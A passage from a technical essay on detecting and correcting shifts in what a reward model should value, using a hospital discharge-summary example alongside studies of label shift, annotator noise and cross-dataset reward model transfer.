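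In one experiment, researchers used DANN to transfer digit recognition between three collections of images. Accuracy on the new images rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the old training images kept rising, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline. The labeling standard had not changed, since a handwritten 7 is a 7 in every collection. The researchers attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit appeared.

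Pseudo-labelling uses the model's own predictions as labels for new inputs. Ackermann and colleagues compare their method with Reward Learning on Policy, which refits a reward model on a language model's latest responses, using either pseudo-labels or unsupervised representation learning. On the children's ward, the hospital's reward model would label 90% of the brief summaries and 50% of the detailed ones as approved. A new model fitted to those labels would learn the same rewards. Pseudo-labels can help a model apply an unchanged standard to unfamiliar inputs, but they come from the old verdicts, so they can't consistently differ from them.

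Developers can also use a model's confidence to predict its accuracy. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the model's old error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is their predicted error rate in the new conditions. These predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks use distorted or newly collected pictures of the same objects, so the correct labels stay the same. In the hospital example, the predicted error rate would be the same in both versions. Garg and colleagues say that their method must fail on some kinds of shift.

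A larger reward model would estimate the adult doctors' approval rates more accurately, but those rates are already exact in the example. A pretrained language model, however, also contains information from outside the labels. It might have learned from medical texts that children's doses depend on weight, and so predict that doctors will reject a child's summary that omits those doses. The bound still holds, because the same model with the same data gives the same answer in both versions. The outside information can only make that answer more likely to be right for the true version.

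In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such knowledge helps. They turned US census records into text, used a language model to convert the text into embeddings, and trained small networks on these to predict outcomes such as income. They then tested the networks on people from other states, using 7,650 pairs of states and tasks. Among pairs with a clear winner, the embeddings beat every method based on the original data in 85% of cases for income, 78% for whether someone had moved house, and only 45% for public health insurance.

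Further training on 32 labels from the new state raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. The labels helped most where P(y|x) had changed most. They improved performance by an average of 5.4 percentage points in the 500 insurance pairs most affected by this change, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550. The networks without this extra training also had some help from the new state, because the researchers used 32 of its labels to choose their settings. General knowledge was useful but didn't reliably replace information about the new conditions.

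### When only the share of good outcomes changes

Unlabelled inputs can reveal one kind of change in P(y|x), label shift, in which P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients had it. In January the model finds pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease may still look the same on an X-ray, but the same ambiguous image is more likely to mean pneumonia during an outbreak.

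The full weight for a label then reduces to P_U(y)/P_L(y). With two possible verdicts, only the new share of approvals is unknown, and the mix of inputs can determine it. On the adult wards, 720 of the 820 approved summaries are brief (88%), as are 80 of the 180 rejected ones (44%). Suppose a surgical ward has no labels, 70% of its summaries are brief, and its approved and rejected summaries look like those on the adult wards. If θ is the share approved,

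0.878θ + 0.444(1 − θ) = 0.70,

which gives θ = 0.59. By Bayes' rule, the approval rates on this ward are 0.878 × 0.59/0.70 = 0.74 for brief summaries and 0.122 × 0.59/0.30 = 0.24 for detailed ones. The hospital has learned a changed reward without a single new verdict.

Lipton and colleagues extend this to complicated inputs and to more than two labels by replacing "brief" with the output of a classifier. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but its outputs must differ enough between labels for the equations to have one solution. Every label that occurs in the new conditions must also occur in the old data.

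The result depends entirely on assuming label shift. If the surgical ward had a covariate shift instead, mean approval would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, not 0.59. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same labels and unlabelled inputs fit either kind of shift. Every classifier's error rate differs between the two, so no method can estimate it correctly from those data in both cases.

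Sometimes the inputs do rule out label shift. Any mixture of approved and rejected summaries from the adult wards is between 44% and 88% brief, but on the children's ward only 20% are. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, estimate the share of approvals with a formula that becomes, in this case,

(0.20 − 0.444) / (0.878 − 0.444) = −0.56.

A share can't be negative, so approved summaries, rejected summaries or both must look different on the children's ward. Vaz and colleagues replace estimates below 0 with 0, which would hide this warning, so the hospital should look at the original figure. They also provide a formal test of a weaker version of the assumption. But the estimate is −0.56 in both versions of the example, so ruling out label shift doesn't help the hospital work out which version is true.

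Label shift is also a mild problem for a reward model, because it multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for every input. On the adult wards the odds are 9 for brief summaries and 1 for detailed ones. On the surgical ward they are about 2.8 and 0.32, so the odds for brief summaries are still nine times as high. The ranking stays the same, and the log-odds scores in the Bradley–Terry model all shift by the same amount. An AI trained to maximise the reward would therefore write the same summaries with or without the correction. The correction matters if the hospital uses the score itself, for example to send any summary with less than a 60% chance of approval back for rewriting.

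Label shift is a less natural assumption for approvals than for diseases, because a doctor's verdict depends on the text of the summary. The assumption might be reasonable if the verdict reflected an earlier fact that shaped the summary, such as whether its writer had seen the patient's complete record.

### Knowledge that links the old reward to the new one

Other assumptions can make the new reward identifiable. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) relaxes label shift by letting P(x|y) change by a factor h(x) that is the same for every label. Some inputs can then become more common, but h(x) cancels in the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of rejection. These odds still change by the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same.

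Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow changes that can reverse a ranking. In their model, called sparse joint shift, the labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features given those labels and features stays the same. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, those who leave look much as they did before. Unlabelled data can then reveal the change if the remaining features differ enough between customers who leave and those who stay. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) focuses on changes in the probability of each label given a few known features.

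To apply this to the hospital, suppose summaries also differ in whether they include a follow-up date. On the adult wards, 80% of approved brief summaries and 40% of rejected brief summaries include one. Suppose also that these percentages hold on the children's ward, where 52% of brief summaries include a date. The approval rate p for brief summaries there then satisfies 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.52, which gives p = 0.3, the correct answer in version 2.

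But this assumption could easily fail. The children's doctors reject brief summaries because they lack doses, and a missing dose may have nothing to do with whether a summary names a date. If dates were as common as on the adult wards, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of the brief summaries would name a date, and the equation would give p = 0.9. The method detects a changed standard only if approved and rejected summaries still differ in the same ways as before. This assumption is hardest to justify when the doctors have new reasons for rejecting summaries.

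A simpler assumption is that no approval rate has changed by more than a set limit. If the limit is 0.1, mean approval on the children's ward is between 0.48 and 0.68, and brief summaries still rank first, at 0.8 or more against 0.6 or less. The ranking holds as long as each rate changes by less than 0.2. In version 2 the rates changed by 0.6 and 0.4, and the hospital couldn't have learned from the unlabelled summaries that its limit was too low.

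An assumption can also be true but too weak to help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case where a classifier based on one of two features would work in both the old and new conditions. Both features fit the old labels equally well, and no amount of unlabelled data shows which one to use.

If the hospital can't justify any of these assumptions, it can still act on how likely it thinks each version is. Let p now be the probability of version 2. Writing only brief summaries has an expected approval rate of 0.9 − 0.6p, and writing only detailed ones has 0.5 + 0.4p, so detailed summaries are better if p is above 0.4. Someone who knows how doctors calculate children's doses might well put p higher than that. The adult labels and unlabelled summaries are equally likely in both versions, so they can't change p, but a verdict from the children's ward can. Doctors there would reject a brief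 summary 70% of the time in version 2 and 10% of the time in version 1, so one such rejection multiplies the odds of version 2 by seven.

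## Testing for a change in what is valued

A single verdict from the children's ward can change the odds so much that even a few are worth having. The hospital has to decide how many to collect, on which summaries and from whom. Before paying for any, it can run some tests on the unlabelled summaries it already has.

### Tests that need no verdicts

The test that takes the least work reuses the classifier that estimates importance weights by distinguishing old inputs from new ones. The hospital measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out summaries, half from each setting. If both settings produced the same mix of inputs, accuracy would be about 50%. Here the best rule labels every brief summary "adult" and every detailed one "children's", which is right 80% of the time. On 100 held-out summaries, random guessing would do that well less than once in a billion attempts.

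*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting differences between old and new inputs. The best method used a pretrained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers, then applied a standard two-sample test to those numbers. Classifiers trained to separate old inputs from new ones were more helpful for identifying what had changed.

The hospital's classifier would be right 80% of the time in both versions of the example, because its inputs don't include verdicts. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) note in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that without true labels from the new conditions, covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify. Their test, the Detectron, looks for covariate shift that is likely to cause errors. It trains extra models to agree with the original on old data while disagreeing with it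 as much as possible on new inputs. If they can do both, the old labels don't determine the right answers for the new inputs. The test can work with as few as ten new inputs, which makes it a useful check for missing support. But it would not flag the children's ward in either version, because the adult labels thoroughly cover both kinds of summary.

### How many fresh verdicts it takes

To detect concept shift, the hospital needs verdicts from the new conditions and must keep each verdict with its input. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows why with two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, that follow the same normal distribution. The old rule is Y = X₁²X₂ plus noise, and the new one is Y = X₁X₂² plus noise. Swapping the names of the inputs turns one rule into the other, so Y has the same distribution under both. Tests on 50,000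 samples found no difference in the distribution of the inputs or of Y, although the rule had changed.

The hospital should therefore compare verdicts within one kind of summary. It can choose which kind to send out, because selecting by input does not affect the approval rate for that input. Suppose children's doctors judge ten brief summaries, and the hospital concludes that version 1 is true if they approve at least seven. The two possible errors have these probabilities:

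- **Version 1 is true, but doctors approve six or fewer:** 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013.
- **Version 2 is true, but doctors approve seven or more:** 0.0090 + 0.0014 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.011.

Ten verdicts are therefore enough to distinguish an approval rate of 0.9 from one of 0.3, with about a 1% chance of error in either direction. Detailed summaries need more verdicts because the rates to be distinguished, 0.5 and 0.9, are closer together. With twenty verdicts and a cutoff of 15 approvals, the chance of mistaking a rate of 0.5 for 0.9 is about 2%, and the chance of the reverse error is about 1%.

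Ten verdicts are enough only because the hospital is choosing between two very different rates. Nine approvals out of ten would fit any true rate from about 0.55 to nearly 1, so they wouldn't show that the standard was unchanged. To detect a change from p₀ to p₁, the approximate number of verdicts is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 takes (0.588 + 0.336)²/0.01, or about 86 verdicts. A fall to 0.7 takes 24, and a fall to 0.85 takes 316.

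A hospital that uses the reward only to rank summaries doesn't need to detect changes smaller than 0.2, because they leave the adult ranking the same. Detecting a change of 0.2 takes 24 verdicts on brief summaries, and detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 takes 47 verdicts on detailed ones.

These figures assume the old rate is known, which is reasonable with 800 adult labels for brief summaries. If the hospital had to measure both rates, it would need about 200 verdicts on each ward to tell 0.9 from 0.8. The formula also assumes independent verdicts, but one strict doctor can lower the rate for a whole batch. If each doctor judges 20 summaries, and verdicts from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, so the hospital needs about 250 verdicts instead of 86. Adding doctors then helps more than adding summaries per doctor.

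Real texts don't fall into two kinds, so the hospital may need a test that handles many features at once. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that standard two-sample tests cannot directly test P(y|x). Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, get round this by subtraction. They measure the difference between the old and new conditions with the KL divergence, which splits exactly:

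total shift = shift in inputs + shift in verdicts given inputs.

The test trains two classifiers to tell old data from new, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and verdicts. If the verdicts make old and new easier to tell apart, the standard has changed. On the children's ward, the part of the difference due to inputs is 0.83 in both versions. The part due to verdicts is 0 in version 1 and 0.2 × 1.03 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.50 in version 2.

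To check whether such a figure could arise by chance, Maia Polo and colleagues fit a model of the verdicts to labelled data, then repeatedly draw artificial verdicts from it for the new inputs, recomputing the measure each time. A poor model can cause false alarms. If the hospital's model gave every summary a 0.82 chance of approval, version 1's true mean of 0.58 would look like a changed standard. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed models, has a similar weakness. It reweights the old data to match the new inputs and then checks whether new labels look unusual, so an alarm means either that the standard has changed or that the weights are inaccurate.

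### Judging the same inputs under both conditions

Comparing verdicts within one kind of input can still mislead, because inputs of the same kind can differ in other ways. Brief summaries from the children's ward might be worse written than brief ones from the adult wards, and doctors would then approve fewer of them even if their standard had not changed. The cleanest test avoids this problem by using the same texts in both conditions.

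For the hospital, that means asking one doctor to judge the same summary twice, once as a document about an adult and once as one about a child. The text, doctor, question and instructions stay the same, so a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the context. The summaries must plausibly describe either patient, and the two sessions should be far enough apart that the doctor doesn't remember the earlier verdict.

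If the conditions differ in whose judgement counts, each condition needs its own judge. Suppose a doctor from the adult ward and a doctor from the children's ward each judge the same 20 brief summaries. If both approve 90% and their verdicts are independent, they will disagree on about 20 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.6 summaries, with neither one consistently stricter. In version 2 they will disagree on about 13, and the adult-ward doctor will approve all but one of those. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. The hospital would need several doctors from each ward to distinguish a difference between wards from a difference between two people.

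Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, held nearly everything except context fixed, though their judge was an AI model. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, o3, scored each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, both with and without a profile of the user. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when o3 was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

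The instructions for the two conditions differed slightly, which might have made the judge stricter. But scores for low-vulnerability users stayed level or rose, and a generally stricter judge would have lowered those too. The result is good evidence that the right score depends on information outside the text, at least by o3's standard. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate these scores against human experts.

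Other studies change the judge. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), eye doctors compared an AI system's answer with a human expert's on 100 cases, without being told who had written each one. One consultant, one fellow and one resident judged each case. Preferences varied with seniority, but the study had only three doctors at each level, so personal taste could account for much of the difference.

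Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited far more judges: 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses from a shared pool of 1,761. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Each response had only about three raters, so the comparison depends on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between responses. People within each group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

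*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger dataset that might support matched tests. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries ranked responses to pre-specified prompts, following instructions to rely on their own preferences. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on diabetes, compares patients' experiences with doctors' ratings. It acknowledges that the two groups saw different AI outputs, so differences between the groups could come from the outputs.

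### Judge noise and changed instructions

People often give different answers when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If doctors were equally inconsistent, a 30% disagreement rate between wards would not be evidence that the wards had different standards.

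In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger scale. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions twice in every session. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question changed 6–20% of the time on average. Answers changed more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

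Some of these changes may have been real. Many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The hospital could ask its doctors for theirs, since "No weight-based dose" is much better evidence for version 2 than an unexplained rejection.

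Noise can look like a concept shift if it differs between conditions. Suppose the children's doctors share the adult doctors' standard but are so rushed that they decide a quarter of cases at random. Their approval rate for brief summaries would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.9, and a test with 86 verdicts would probably detect the difference. This kind of noise can move a rate towards 0.5 but not past it, so it could not produce the 0.3 in version 2 or reverse the ranking of the two kinds of summary.

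Actual noise may be less symmetric. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Two batches of labels could therefore differ this much only because one had more careless annotators.

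A good test repeats some summaries on each ward, so that the hospital can compare the disagreement between wards with how much doctors disagree with their own earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues also shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to stop participants recognising the repeated questions.

Changed instructions are harder to detect afterwards. If the adult doctors answered "Is this summary accurate?" and the children's doctors answered "Could the next doctor rely on this summary alone?", brief summaries would do worse on the children's ward even if both groups had the same standard. Asking each group to judge the same summaries again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each group would be consistent. The hospital has to keep the original wording, examples and rating scale, or give both versions of the instructions to the same doctors and measure how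 their verdicts differ.

### When the conditions share no inputs

If none of the new inputs resemble the old ones, comparing their labels cannot separate a change in the standard from a change in the inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues' method assumes that every new input could also have occurred under the old conditions. Chen and Xia's method pairs nearby inputs and produces a number, but that number mixes covariate shift with concept shift.

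The hospital can instead create shared inputs by giving doctors who treat adults the summaries of children's cases, along with the relevant facts about the patients. It can also edit real summaries, for example by removing the doses from a detailed one, and ask both groups of doctors to judge the result.

If the old judges are unavailable or have no view on the new cases, the hospital can't find out which kind of shift occurred, but it can still measure whether the old reward predicts the new verdicts. If the reward doesn't predict them, the hospital needs new labels whatever the cause. Once an AI is training on the reward, the hospital also has to choose which of the AI's changing outputs to label.

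### Reward models tested on unfamiliar datasets

Most published evidence on how well reward models transfer comes from a method that requires fewer resources: training a model on one preference dataset and measuring its accuracy on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used this method to study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong student model learns from labels produced by a weaker teacher model. Researchers use this setup to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

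The study used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, a small model learned from half of the true labels and then labelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. Le and colleagues repeated this for two model families, Llama and Qwen. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, from which it had seen no examples. They also trained a strong model directly on true labels.

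These are the accuracies of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Guessing would give 50%. The last row gives the accuracy of a strong model trained on the true labels of whichever dataset is being tested.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, standard training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
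| Strong model, true HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Strong model, true labels of the tested dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

Le and colleagues use three main measures, all in percentage points:

- **Raw gain:** the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on.
- **Out-of-distribution gain:** the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset.
- **Net transfer score:** the out-of-distribution gain, minus any amount by which the student fell below its teacher on the original dataset.

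With standard training, the Llama student's raw gain was 1.71 on HelpSteer3 and 1.46 on Anthropic Helpful. The net score matters for methods such as SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose labels. SEAM gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset was overwriting general knowledge that the student had gained in pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and minimises

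preference loss + λ × (squared distance between the two models' internal representations of the responses).

They set λ to 0.0001 and applied the penalty to the final layer. The penalty added about 14% to training time in a representative run. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. This count overstates the number of separate successes, because ANCHOR's student never fell below its teacher on the original dataset, which made its out-of-distribution gain equal to its net score in every setting.

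ANCHOR also had a clear failure. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.33 points on that dataset but scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, where the teacher scored 59.43%. The net score was −2.61, and it stayed negative when Le and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty or moved it to other layers. The strong Qwen model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the weak teacher on Anthropic Helpful, scoring 58.40%.

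Models trained on true labels also lost accuracy in most other transfers. In the table, the strong Llama model falls from 79.3% on HelpSteer3 to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.4 points. Anthropic Helpful seems to be a harder dataset, since even a model trained on that dataset's labels reaches 72.6%. This difference in difficulty accounts for 6.7 points of the drop, and training on a different dataset accounts for the other 11.7.

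Training on another dataset's true labels lowered accuracy by an average of 5.22 points across all 24 transfers. Using a weak teacher's labels instead lowered it by a further 1.15 points with standard training and 0.23 points with ANCHOR. Better labels from the same source would therefore recover only a small part of the loss. The accuracies also imply that the drop from training on another dataset's true labels was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points).

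### Why the lost accuracy has no clear cause

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in several ways at once and that the experiments cannot separate the effects, so the results do not establish that people disagree more about helpfulness than about harm. Prompts average 162 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 565 in HelpSteer3, and preferred responses average 56 and 389. For labels, Anthropic Helpful uses people's choices between two responses, HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback uses ratings from GPT-4.

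*Feedback Forensics* (2025) illustrates the same problem with individual traits. The labels in two preference datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, favoured politer responses (with strengths of 0.14 and 0.15), but those in a third, from an online chatbot arena, showed almost no preference for them (0.01). The arena's users may care less about politeness, or politeness may have been less relevant to their prompts.

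The size of a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether what is valued has changed either. A model that predicts approval for every summary loses 24 points when moved to the children's ward in version 1, where no verdict has changed, but only 4 in version 2, where the doctors' ranking has reversed. In a study of 15 prediction tasks on tabular data, Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy in the original conditions and the change in the overall share of each label together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under shift. That share can change under either covariate shift or concept shift.

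A reward model can also fail because of superficial wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models reversed their preferences after edits that kept the substance of both responses. In one example, a model stopped preferring the correct answer to a factual question after the researchers added a warning to that answer and a reassuring sentence to the wrong one. The researchers searched for edits that cause reversals, so these cases don't show how often ordinary differences in style cause them.

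High accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset is easier to interpret. The strong Llama model trained on RAIL's true labels matched 96.48% of PKU-SafeRLHF's verdicts, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels matched only 89.28%. The standard learned from RAIL therefore rarely conflicts with PKU-SafeRLHF's verdicts on those responses. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 81.19% on RAIL. This asymmetry suggests that models can learn something from RAIL's examples that they can't learn from PKU-SafeRLHF's, though the two datasets' standards might also differ on RAIL's responses.

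A cross-labelling experiment would settle the question. Researchers would take response pairs from HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful and have annotators label both sets under both datasets' instructions. They would then train a reward model on HelpSteer3 pairs with HelpSteer3-style labels and measure its accuracy three times:

1. on new HelpSteer3 pairs with HelpSteer3-style labels
2. on Anthropic Helpful pairs with HelpSteer3-style labels
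3. on Anthropic Helpful pairs with Anthropic-style labels.

Only the inputs change between the first two measurements, so the drop in accuracy between them measures the effect of covariate shift, including any difference in difficulty. Only the labelling standard changes between the last two. In Le and colleagues' results, the first accuracy is 79% and the third is 61%. With those figures, the change in inputs would explain the whole loss if the second accuracy were also 61%, and the change in labels would explain it if the second were 79%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy near 61% is about 3 points, small enough to distinguish the two cases.

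The annotators should judge some pairs twice, so that researchers can subtract ordinary inconsistency. Using the same people for both sets of instructions would separate the effect of the instructions from any difference between groups recruited for each dataset. UltraFeedback would be the cheapest dataset to start with. If the version of GPT-4 that rated its responses is still available, researchers could use it with the same instructions to rate the other datasets' pairs without hiring anyone.

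## Learning a reward that has changed

Suppose doctors on the children's ward reject seven of ten brief summaries, and the hospital accepts that version 2 is true. The adult reward is now wrong for that ward. The hospital can collect more verdicts there, add the ward to the reward model's input, or show the model a few of the new doctors' choices so it can adapt. If it only suspects a change, it can keep several candidate rewards and act cautiously given all of them.

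### New labels, and what to do with the old ones

The most dependable option is to fit a fresh reward to verdicts from the children's ward. The adult labels are still right for the adult wards, but the hospital must decide whether they should influence the children's reward too. For brief summaries it could use a weighted average:

estimate = α × (approval rate in the new labels) + (1 − α) × (old approval rate).

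If the true new rate is p, the rate has changed by δ, and there are n new verdicts, the expected squared error is

α² × p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × δ².

Chance variation in the new verdicts causes the α² part, and reliance on the old standard causes the rest. The error is lowest at

α = δ² / [δ² + p(1 − p)/n].

In version 2, p is 0.3 and δ is 0.6, so with ten verdicts the best α is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.021) = 0.94. The hospital loses almost nothing by discarding the adult labels. If the rate had fallen only from 0.9 to 0.8, the best α would be 0.38, and the old labels should get more weight than the new ones.

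If the hospital has to choose between the old and new labels, the new ones are better once n exceeds p(1 − p)/δ². This threshold is 16 verdicts for a fall to 0.8 and 51 for a fall to 0.85. In version 2 it is below one, so even a single new verdict gives a better estimate, on average, than the old rate.

Zeng and colleagues cite a classical bound with the same trade-off for classifiers. If new labels are a share β of all the labels and get a weight of α in training, then

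extra error ≤ √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) × (sampling error) + 2(1 − α) × (change in inputs + conflict),

where the conflict is the lowest total error that any one classifier can achieve across the old and new conditions. Setting α to 1 discards the old labels and removes everything after the sampling error. But the sampling error is then multiplied by 1/√β, which is 10 if only 1% of the labels are new.

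The hospital doesn't know δ in advance, so it should hold back some new verdicts to check which α predicts them best. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using 64 labels from a new US state. Using half for further training and half to choose settings clearly beat using all 64 to choose settings on two of three prediction tasks, and was slightly better on the third. The technique for further training mattered less.

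A third possibility is to keep the old reward and learn only a correction:

new score = old score + correction.

Learning a correction to the old reward makes sense when the change is simpler than the reward itself. A real reward model would have learned from thousands of labels from the adult ward that doctors want accurate, readable summaries, and the children's doctors probably want that too. If the two groups differ only about doses, the correction needs two numbers. In log-odds, a brief summary's score falls from 2.2 in the adult ward to −0.8 in the children's ward, while a detailed summary's score rises from 0 to 2.2. The correction is −3.0 for every summary, plus 5.2 if the summary includes the doses.

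Adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking, so the correction has to include the feature the doctors disagree about. Asking them for their reasons is probably the easiest way to find it. If the standards differ on many features, the old score is a poor starting point. In version 2, it is further from the truth than a constant score of 0.5, so a small correction would do worse than starting again.

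### Context as an input

Adding the ward to the input keeps the old and new labels from conflicting but, as with education in the census records, it helps only if the ward varies in the labelled data. To see why, suppose the score is

w·x + v·c,

where x describes the summary and c describes the ward. If every label comes from wards with the same description c₀, the data determine w and the total v·c₀, but many different values of v give that total. On a ward described by c₁, the model adds v·c₁, which the labels leave undetermined. It will still produce a score, but that score depends on accidents of training.

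Zeng and colleagues kept the context constant during training. They trained networks on people from one state, attaching the same description of that state's economy to every record, and substituted another state's description for testing. Without further training, the descriptions improved predictions of income but worsened predictions of who had moved house. After training on 32 labels from the new state, descriptions from Wikipedia raised the average score for predicting public health insurance by 1.4 points, but still worsened predictions of who had moved house. They conclude that the right information helps but is hard to identify. Another likely reason for the mixed results is that the networks had no examples of how the outcome changes with the description.

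Once the hospital has labels from both kinds of ward, the context does vary. The formula above would still fail, though, because v·c adds the same amount to every summary on a ward and cannot reverse their order. The model has to let the ward change the effect of detail:

score = 2.2 − 2.2 × detailed − 3.0 × children's + 5.2 × (detailed and children's).

The last two numbers are the earlier correction, so the two methods give the same reward in this example. A neural network can learn such a combination without anyone specifying it, but it needs labels for both brief and detailed summaries on both kinds of ward.

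Predicting the standard on a ward with no labels requires labels from a much wider variety of wards. Labels from only two kinds of ward aren't enough to determine whether the difference in standards comes from the patients' age, the head of the department or the ward's software. Adding labels from maternity, adolescent and geriatric wards would help separate these explanations.

### Adapting to one person's choices

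Collecting hundreds of verdicts for every ward or doctor would be slow. Developers can instead train the reward model to infer a judge's preferences from a few of that judge's past choices, given in the prompt. Adapting to a new judge this way is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

Sun, Xu and Wei studied this approach in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They assume that everyone judges responses by the same features but weights them differently. In their model, which is a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, a person with weights θ prefers the first of two responses with probability σ(θ·d), where d is the difference between the responses' features. The reward model takes several of the person's comparisons as input, each labelled z = 1 or z = −1, and predicts the person's choice on a new pair.

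The theory covers a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that real transformers use to combine parts of their input. The model estimates θ by averaging z × d over the examples and multiplying this average, m, by a fixed matrix U learned from other people's comparisons. With unlimited examples, m equals the average of tanh(θ·d/2) × d. Since tanh levels off at 1, doubling a person's weights does not double m, so no single matrix can turn m back into θ for everyone.

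The proof uses a case with one feature, which also shows how large the errors can be. The feature is brevity, and p is the probability that a doctor prefers a brief summary to a detailed one. Then θ = log[p/(1 − p)] and m = 2p − 1. If the model trains on doctors whose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best value of U is about 2.6.

| True p | True θ | Model's estimate of θ | Model's predicted p |
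|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.55 | 0.93 |

The model misestimates how strong the preferences are, but it always gets their direction right. With several features, this error could also change rankings.

Sun and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their much broader conclusion that binary comparisons make it impossible to adapt to unseen people, even with expressive transformers and unlimited data. In the last row of the table, m is 0.98, and log[(1 + m)/(1 − m)] gives the correct value, 4.60. The comparisons therefore contain the information needed to recover the answer, but the fixed linear step fails to extract it.

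The same is true with many features. The average m is the gradient, with respect to θ, of the average of 2 log cosh(θ·d/2). This function is strictly convex if the compared responses differ in every direction, so two different sets of weights can't produce the same m.

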